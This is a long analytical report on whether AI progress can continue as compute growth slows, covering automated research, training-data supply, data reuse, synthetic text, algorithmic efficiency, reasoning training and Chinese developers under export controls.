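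But the feedback is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Epoch AI finds that this spending has recently doubled about every month.

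These figures measure OpenAI's inputs, and the returns may be much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot picking apples. Once the robot has picked every apple it can reach, running it longer adds little, and only a more capable robot would help.

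METR's review of Anthropic is better evidence that AI already matters for the pace of progress. It attributed most of a twofold speed-up on well-defined tasks to the use of AI in development. But Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly, so the review suggests that AI can add to the effect of growing compute, but doesn't show whether AI could replace that growth.

#### What fixed compute might allow

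*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what would happen if compute and human staff stopped growing. Progress could then accelerate only if AI improved fast enough in two ways. It would have to do more research work with each unit of compute, since otherwise the number of automated researchers would stay fixed. It would also have to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the work left to humans would limit progress. If half of the tasks were automated, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold under the paper's central assumptions.

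The share of tasks seems to be growing fast enough, but it is less clear that efficiency is. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain required. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. Progress never became self-sustaining in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

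His model also leaves out the compute that developers need for experiments and training, and covers only the compute that runs the automated researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments or training could therefore prevent an acceleration even if both of his conditions hold.

Better algorithms may need large training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only up to the scale of the compute available, and capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing, however good the research is. They also give the counterargument that developers may have found methods suited to large runs simply because their runs kept getting larger. If compute became scarce, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small runs.

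In a research note on the same work, METR (2026) reports that Whitfill and Cunningham think the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Whitfill was also lead author on the proportional model, whose assumptions exclude such an acceleration. His forecast therefore applies only while compute remains the main limit on research. That is probably still the case, since even a generous estimate of the feedback falls well short of the threshold, but agent use is growing so quickly that this is a weak basis for forecasts beyond the next few years.

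### Why capabilities have kept rising

AI progress has not slowed in step with growth in new computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's figures, new capacity has doubled about half as often since 2024 as it did in 2023. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to its pace since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report a record of 174 for November, which would make the rise faster. METR's horizon has also grown faster, doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025.

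The delay between selling chips and seeing their effect on AI progress explains little of this. Chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to use, and the cloud company CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks by late 2025. Experiments and training then take some months more. Even a delay of a year would not have hidden a slowdown that began in 2024.

The growing share of compute that frontier developers use explains much more. OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.4-fold in 2025, so compute growth did not slow at the developer whose data the proportional model uses. With the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, fourfold growth in compute and a threefold gain from algorithms should add about 16 points a year to the index, close to the actual rise up to September. With only 2.5-fold growth in OpenAI's compute, the same calculation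 gives 13 points if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, or 11 if their improvement slows in proportion. The continued rise in the index is therefore no evidence that AI can progress without growth in compute, because that growth has not yet slowed for the leading developers.

But a larger share can't explain why the horizon's growth sped up by about half, because OpenAI's compute grew only slightly faster than before. The most likely cause is better methods, such as reinforcement learning and AI assistance in research, although the tests may account for some of the speedup. The speedup weakens the proportional model, which depends on a steady trend in the horizon.

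The effect of slower compute growth depends on where the recent gain came from. If the new methods made each unit of compute more productive, the horizon's growth would still slow in proportion, and with compute growing 1.5-fold a year, the horizon would double every 14 months. If the whole gain came from sources that don't need growing compute, only the older part of the trend would slow, and the horizon would double about every 7 months.

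Which is closer to the truth should become clear after frontier developers run out of compute to take from others, perhaps from 2028. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" even then, because chips will keep improving and developers can still train new models on the compute they have.

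## How much training data is left and how models could learn more from it

Pretraining needs text as well as compute. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs will probably use up the good public text between 2027 and 2030, about when lithography machines become scarce. Progress from pretraining would then slow gradually rather than stop. Slower compute growth would postpone the shortage, because smaller training runs need less text.

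### How much text a model needs

The scaling law given earlier has a fuller version with a separate term for data. Researchers at DeepMind published it in 2022, and it is known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error on new text, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model (its parameters), and D is the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the lowest possible error, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the error from too little data.

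Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. If α and β are about equal, error is lowest when N and D both grow with the square root of compute. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives D = √(20C/6). For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4e25 FLOP, this comes to 11.5 trillion tokens, and Meta used about 15 trillion. A run of 2e29 FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would need about 820 trillion.

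The square root is only approximate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimated α at 0.28 and β at 0.44 from models of up to 600 million parameters. With those values, four times the compute calls for 1.7 times the data instead of twice as much.

Suppose the largest run now uses 30 trillion tokens and the usable supply is 300 trillion. How long the supply lasts depends on how fast compute grows:

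| Growth of compute a year | Growth of data needed a year | Years until one run needs 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 3.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 5.0 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 11 |

At fourfold growth, finding twice as much text delays the date when it runs out by only one year. Even a large error in the estimated supply therefore shifts that date by only a year or two.

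Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. SmolLM2, a small open model, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 6,500 per parameter. If frontier developers used 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a training run with the same amount of compute would need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and the shortage would arrive about a year earlier.

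### How much text is left

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. The revised version works roughly as follows:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes a token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
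2. Much of this text is too poor to help. They estimate that developers can use 10% to 40% of it without making the model worse.
3. Developers can train on the same text several times, which they count as multiplying the supply by 3 to 5.

Using 20% of the text and a multiplier of 4 gives 408 trillion tokens, close to their central figure of 400 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to need that much between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

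The 400 trillion tokens already include repetition, so adjusting for it again would count it twice. The amount of distinct, usable text is only about 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

Later figures are broadly consistent with the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, compared with the 2.4-fold Villalobos and colleagues had assumed, and that frontier training runs could use all public human text before 2030. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a year later Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, some of it generated by other models. That is also a 2.4-fold increase, though two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit.

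New writing won't add much to the supply of training data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by 3% a year.

### What would happen when the text ran out

The Chinchilla law suggests that progress would weaken slowly. A developer with no new text can still put extra compute into a larger model, which lowers the A/N^α term but leaves B/D^β where it was. Suppose each term is 0.1, both exponents are 0.3, and compute grows fourfold a year:

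| Year | Fall in error if data grows too | Fall in error if data is fixed | Fixed as a share of growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 49% |

With these round numbers, it takes until the eighth year for the yearly gain to fall below a quarter of what it would have been. Prediction error is only loosely related to what a model can do, so this isn't a forecast of capabilities. But it shows why progress need not stall in the year text runs out.

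The real decline would probably be faster. In the Chinchilla law, having too little data worsens a small model's performance as much as a large one's. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that it harms larger models more. Larger models can more easily memorise a small body of text without learning patterns that carry over to new text.

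### Using the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied how much a model gains from additional passes over its training text. Lovelace and colleagues restate their formula as:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. Villalobos and colleagues took the results to mean that repetition can increase effective data by 3 to 15 times at most. With R* at 15, near the top of that range, the extra passes are worth this much compared with fresh text:

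- 1st extra pass: 97%
- 4th: 79%
- 10th: 53%
- 30th: 14%

Four passes in all then count as 3.7 times the original text, and no number of passes counts as more than 16.

More repetition can also make a model worse, which this formula doesn't allow for. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters, with up to 16 passes over the data. Their simplest formula adds a penalty to the Chinchilla law, proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with repetition (R) and with the size of the model relative to its text (N/U). They then tested both formulas for a developer with 500 million tokens and 2e19 FLOP. The best choice under the older formula was a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while under theirs it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model did better on new text.

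Qin and colleagues find that R* shrinks as models and datasets grow. By their formula, repeating text can add as much as about four more copies of it would for a model of 600 million parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter, but only about a quarter of a copy for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If so, 100 trillion usable tokens would be worth about 130 trillion instead of 400 trillion, and text would run short in 2027. But this estimate applies the formula to a model almost 700 times larger than any they trained, so it is mainly a reason to doubt the 3- to 5-fold multiplier.

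### Generated text

Models can write new training text in almost unlimited amounts. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

Training only on model-written text fails if developers do it repeatedly, because each round loses some of the rarer content. Suppose a fact appears on average once per million tokens. Even if a model reproduces the original frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the fact will be missing from a million tokens it writes. A new model trained only on that text can't learn the fact or pass it on. Over several rounds, the text becomes more uniform and less like human writing.

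Mixing in human text largely avoids this. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained another model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The second model clearly outperformed the first.

Rewriting is now a common way to generate pretraining text. A model turns an existing page into, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Researchers disagree about whether rewriting still helps large models. Qin and colleagues extrapolate from their small models that it becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 32% rewritten text. Its error was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained with the same compute on natural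 text alone.

That result is weaker evidence against Qin and colleagues than it seems. The large run had plenty of natural text, so it tested whether rewrites are better than ordinary web pages, not whether they can replace missing ones. A third of the average improvement also came from one of the 16 test sources, a set of computer code. The rewriting model had trained on better code than the web pages contained, so it probably passed on some of that knowledge. On one standard collection of English web text, the rewrites made no real difference.

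A smaller experiment by Roberts and colleagues is closer to a real shortage. They used only 5 billion tokens of web text and rewrote it with a model the same size as the one they wanted to train. The rewriting model had learned from the same 5 billion tokens, plus 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model. Mixtures with rewritten text beat the best result from repetition alone at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. For answering questions, however, natural text remained better until the compute budget exceeded what six passes over the data would require.

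Rewriting also takes compute. Training a model with N parameters takes 6N operations per token, and reading and rewriting the original takes another 4N if the rewriting model is the same size. Each rewritten token therefore takes two thirds more compute than a natural one.

### Other sources of data

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which they thought too little to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI has been more optimistic. Its 2024 analysis projected that pictures, sound and video would triple the available data, and *AI in 2030* gives a possible increase of tenfold or more. If compute grows fourfold a year, tripling the data would delay a shortage by 1.6 years and a tenfold increase would delay it by 3.3 years. Both delays depend on models learning as much from video as from text, which nobody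 has shown. A model probably learns less about programming or law from a million hours of street scenes than from books.

Social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But the text belongs to several competing companies, so a developer would need licences from all of them. Much of it is private conversation, and it is probably lower in quality than web pages.

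Developers can also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Once training runs use 100 trillion tokens, those words would cover less than one year's growth in demand. Paying people makes more sense for small amounts of specialised material, such as hard problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and the model generated trillions of tokens attempting them. This type of training needs much less human text than pretraining, so a shift towards it would slow the growth in demand.

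### The comparison with children

All of these sources add data. A breakthrough in data efficiency would instead let models learn more from the data they have. People usually cite how children learn as evidence that this is possible.

Estimates of how much speech children hear vary several-fold, but 20,000 words a day is a reasonable round number. By age 13, that adds up to 95 million words, or about 120 million tokens. Llama 3.1 trained on around 125,000 times as many tokens.

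There is good reason to dispute this comparison, because children also see, touch and act on the things that people talk about. If the eyes deliver a megabyte a second, a 13-year-old has taken in about 240 trillion bytes, four times as many as Llama's training text contained. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak, so most of that visual data can't be essential to language.

Evolution may also have done some of a child's training. The human genome can hold less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store what a person knows, but it could contain useful instructions for how to learn. Llama 3.1 also learned things no child knows, such as how to write in many languages and something about most academic subjects. Some of its extra data went into learning those things, and a child would need to read a great deal to match it.

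Children show that a learner can get much more out of 100 million words than today's models do, but we can infer little from this about how to build such a learner or how much compute it would need.

New companies have formed around this idea. Flapping Airplanes launched in early 2026 with $180 million from investors to develop models that learn from far less data. Q Labs runs a public contest called Slowrun, in which entrants train models on 100 million tokens, close to the amount a child hears, with no limit on compute or time. The model with the lowest error on new text wins.

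### Experiments with fixed data and growing compute

With Slowrun's limit of 100 million training tokens, the baseline method in *q0* (2026) matches the error that nanochat, a small open-source training program, reaches with about 1 billion. This tenfold gain in data efficiency depends on the comparison, and ordinary nanochat runs are probably easy to beat when compute is unlimited. Going from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens lowers nanochat's error by only 0.08, so a small improvement in a model can look like a large gain in data efficiency.

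Kim and colleagues used a more demanding comparison. They took 200 million tokens of web text and first did as well as they could with the standard method, trying larger models and more passes until the error began to rise. They then made two changes:

- **Weight decay.** This setting continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero, which makes memorising harder. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. A model of 1.4 billion parameters then did as well as the standard method would with 2.1 times the data.
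- **Ensembles.** They trained five such models separately and averaged their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text, and averaging combines them. The gain rose to 3.75-fold.

They also estimate a 5.17-fold gain from an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models, but this rests on several layers of extrapolation. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so they trained one small model on the output of an eight-model ensemble, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

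The paper's largest gain, 17.5-fold, comes from further training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, slightly above the 39.2% of one model trained on 73 billion. However, the model with more data used settings from an earlier paper. Better settings and repeated passes alone raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so part of the gain probably comes from comparing against a poorly tuned model.

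Most of the excitement about diffusion language models also comes from comparing them with poorly tuned ordinary models. Diffusion models learn by filling in words hidden at random, rather than by predicting the next word. Earlier studies found that they made better use of repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison using models with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens of training data. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's error was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With much heavier weight decay, the diffusion model's error was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The two are about equal, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound.

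Hiding words still helped a little. When Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary models to predict the next word from partly hidden text, the gain beyond that from heavy weight decay was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. This extra training required a second pass through the model for every batch.

### Whether the gains would last at frontier scale

None of these experiments comes close to frontier scale. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and a run on 30 trillion would be almost 19,000 times larger. Their gains held across the four amounts of data they tried, so they expect the gains to persist. Qin and colleagues expect the value of extra passes and rewrites to shrink. The two papers test different methods, so both could be right.

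Cost is a more serious problem. The ensemble of five models, with about 16 passes each, took roughly 1.3e20 FLOP:

6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 200 million tokens × 16 passes × 5 models

Using compute to replace data in this way is extremely inefficient. The ensemble did only as well as the standard method would with 750 million tokens. With the same compute and plenty of text, a developer could have trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion fresh tokens.

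Frontier developers couldn't repeat the experiment in the same proportions with 100 trillion tokens, because that would take about 3e31 FLOP, some 170 times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. They could still use parts of the method, such as heavier weight decay with a few more passes over the data, but the gain would probably be smaller than the 3.75-fold gain in the experiment.

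A different kind of breakthrough would save compute as well as data. Since training takes 6ND operations, a model that learned as much from a tenth of the tokens, at the same size and in one pass, would need a tenth of the compute. People usually have this kind of breakthrough in mind when they point out that children learn language from far fewer words than models do. The methods above mostly use more compute, because they rely on larger models, more passes or several models at once. They could lift a limit on data but would make a shortage of compute worse.

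Data alone is less likely to cause a stall before 2030 because text would run out soonest when developers have the most compute to stretch or replace it. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, text becomes scarce around 2028, but developers will have more compute to repeat and rewrite text and to train on video. If chip supply or funding limits growth to 1.5-fold a year, they will have less compute for those methods, but the existing text will last into the late 2030s. The worst case for pretraining is growth between these rates that uses up the text but leaves too little compute for the substitutes.

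## How far better algorithms can replace computing power

Methods would have to improve faster than they do now to make up for slower growth in compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the yearly gain from methods would have to be 1.6 times as large to keep effective compute growing at its old pace, and if compute growth fell to 1.5-fold, 2.7 times as large. For example, a threefold yearly gain would have to rise to 4.8-fold in the first case and eightfold in the second.

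Algorithms have probably been improving by between twofold and tenfold a year. But much of that gain seems to come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, so it would shrink if compute grew more slowly. Another invention as important as reasoning models could fill the gap for two to five years.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute is needed to reach the same result. This includes gains from better training data, so "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

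Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate with the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave 179 models a capability score based on 38 tests, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of a model's methods. They then worked in three steps:

1. Meta trained the different sizes of each Llama generation with the same methods, so comparing the sizes gives k. The average over three generations was 0.168.
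2. With k known, a model's compute and score give its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. A rise of 0.297 in b is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The first step is the weakest. An estimate based on Llama 2 alone would be a fourfold gain a year, while one based on Llama 3.1 alone would be a 20-fold gain, and the researchers don't know why the two differ so much. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

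Other researchers have used different periods and methods. The standard older estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the researcher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Ho has also given a personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

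| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, up to 2025 | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The 16 and the 60 come from the same data. The median line gives 16, and an average using weights the researcher chose gives 60.

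Catching up is much easier than being first. A later developer can copy published methods, tune a model to well-known tests, and train it on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. That looks like a 30-fold gain, but somebody had to train the teacher first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a more recent example: OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters. (Parameters are only one part of training compute, so the saving in compute could be quite different.)

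Whether frontier progress would stall depends on how much the best models can improve with fixed compute. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, better methods alone would add about 0.3 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 from methods and compute together. Progress would therefore continue at 54% of its current pace if compute stopped growing. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year means the pace could fall to as little as 18% of the current one, which would count as a plateau, or stay as high as 91%, which would hardly be noticeable.

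The 2024 estimate also treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, but companies with more compute probably have better methods, and a statistical model can't easily separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They trained small Transformers and undid one improvement at a time, such as the rule for adjusting the model's numbers or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of these improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, which reads text one word at a time. At small scale, all the changes together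 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate gains are multiplied. The 2024 estimate for the same period was a factor of 22,000.

Most of the difference seems to come from scale. When the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, where the Transformer saves 352-fold. The Chinchilla law's balance between data and model size also matters more at large scale, and saves another 3.7-fold compared with the earlier rule. The remaining improvements they counted save only 2.6-fold:

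352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The gain is about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law account for 88% of it. For someone limited to 1e16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, or about 1.3-fold a year.

These results mean that some apparent algorithmic progress needs no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that growth alone increases the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by 63% a year. By the same relation, the advantage would grow by 37% a year if compute grew 2.5-fold, by 15% if compute grew 1.5-fold, and not at all if compute stopped growing. A forecast that treats these gains as independent of compute will underestimate the effect of a compute slowdown.

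The 352-fold figure deserves some scepticism, since the LSTM experiments used less than 1e17 FLOP and the figure is extrapolated to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's advantage at large scale at only 10- to 50-fold. The evidence that this advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

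A freeze at today's compute would also be less harmful than never having had that compute. Developers would keep the gains they already have, and could try new ideas in very large runs. Finding good ideas might still be difficult, because a method that works well at large scale can look useless in a small experiment. Epoch AI reports that some such methods gave almost no benefit in small tests, or even made the model worse.

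#### Better data

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much of the saving in computing power came from data. (Dwarkesh Patel is a podcast host, not the chip analyst Dylan Patel.) They trained models on combinations of public model designs and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Replacing only the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the computing power needed 12-fold, and replacing only the design cut it 3.7-fold. Replacing both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold found by multiplying the two separate savings.

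Their largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, about four million times less than Llama 3.1 405B. Small models need carefully chosen text because they can store little, and better selection probably helps large models less. Most of the newer datasets are also selected from the same collection of web pages. As text becomes scarce, developers can't discard as much of it.

Still, better data is the best reason to think that methods can improve without larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year while training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do. But developers' total compute was still growing quickly, and they can use it to generate and test training data.

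### The apparent stall of late 2024

In late 2024, news reports claimed that larger pretraining runs at leading developers were bringing smaller improvements than expected. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training that OpenAI released in February 2025, gives some idea of how serious the problem was. Ho and colleagues score it at 2.09, compared with 1.60 for GPT-4, which came out almost two years earlier. The score rose by 0.25 a year, or about 70% of the frontier's pace before April 2024, which is a slowdown rather than a plateau by the standard used here.

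Even so, developers had reason to be disappointed. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, a figure OpenAI has not disclosed, Ho and colleagues' average for k predicts a gain of 0.39 from compute alone. That leaves only 0.10 for two years of better methods, about a sixth of the usual gain. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* still treated whether the returns from pretraining had really faded as an open question.

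#### How reasoning training works

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. To train such a model, a developer starts with a pretrained model and gives it problems whose answers a program can check. The model might write 16 attempts at each problem, reasoning at length before each answer.

In a common version of the method, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The program then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts and less likely to produce that of the failures. Over many problems, the model gets better at checking its work and trying another approach when the first one fails.

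If a model fails all 16 of its attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning, it learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of succeeding at least once in 16, while a model that succeeds once in 10 has an 81% chance. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed often enough to learn. On this account, developers couldn't have skipped the large pretraining runs.

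#### Whether it was a breakthrough

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models gave the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost much more to run. If methods normally become three to six times as efficient each year, the shift delivered one to two years of progress at once. A jump that large counts as a breakthrough, even though the idea behind it was old.

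Ho and colleagues find that progress roughly doubled in speed, but the timing is less clear. Every model that advanced their frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, yet their best estimate for when progress sped up is April 2024, before o1 existed. Their method also detected a speed-up in 38% of artificial datasets that didn't contain one.

A second breakthrough worth tenfold more compute would help for a limited time. It would make up for slower compute growth for:

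- 4.9 years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold
- 2.3 years if compute grew 1.5-fold
- 1.7 years if compute stopped growing

The events of 2024 don't show that a shortage will produce such a breakthrough when it is needed. OpenAI had the new method before the press reported a stall, and had growing amounts of compute to develop it.

### Whether reinforcement learning is too expensive to scale

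Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post on his exchange with Epoch AI, reports his estimate that it takes about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match the benefit of a 100-fold increase in inference compute. If that relation holds throughout, a 10-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute is worth only about a 3.2-fold increase in inference compute.

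This didn't matter much while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Multiplying the second by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 200. Those two steps are manageable, but a third raises the total to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much compute. Redwood Research likewise expected that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had caught up with the compute available.

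Epoch AI replied that Ord had too little data. His estimate rests mainly on charts that OpenAI published with o1, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. His ratio could therefore be far off, and better training methods could change it.

Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, something that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in two to three years. Some of the decline comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. If each dollar buys 49% more computing power a year, as Epoch AI estimates for chips, better methods and thinner profit margins account for the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year.

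Ord's exact ratio may be wrong, but the calculation of how many steps developers can take doesn't depend on it. The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly only while it was a small share of training compute. Once it takes up much of a developer's training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total, so progress from this route will also slow if compute growth does. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at its usual pace or faster until November 2026, so there is no sign of such a slowdown yet.

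### Chinese developers under export controls

American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so Chinese developers provide a partial test of how far better algorithms can replace computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States.

Smuggling has added to this, but probably not much. Epoch AI finds that trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would buy 100,000 H100s, or about half a percent of the computing power that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025.

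#### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. By the company's own published figures, it saved compute and memory in several ways:

- **Mixture of experts.** V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3e24 FLOP, a twelfth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.
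- **Compressed memory.** A model keeps a record of each token it has read. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses that record to about 70 kilobytes a token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, this is 9 gigabytes instead of 66.
- **Less precise arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

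Mixture of experts was an older idea, and Gundlach and colleagues count it as a twofold saving. DeepSeek invented the compressed memory, which is particularly useful when high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Scarcity may well have encouraged this work, but every developer wants cheaper models, so some of it would probably have happened anyway.

#### How far they trail

In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. The lag may differ for other kinds of work.

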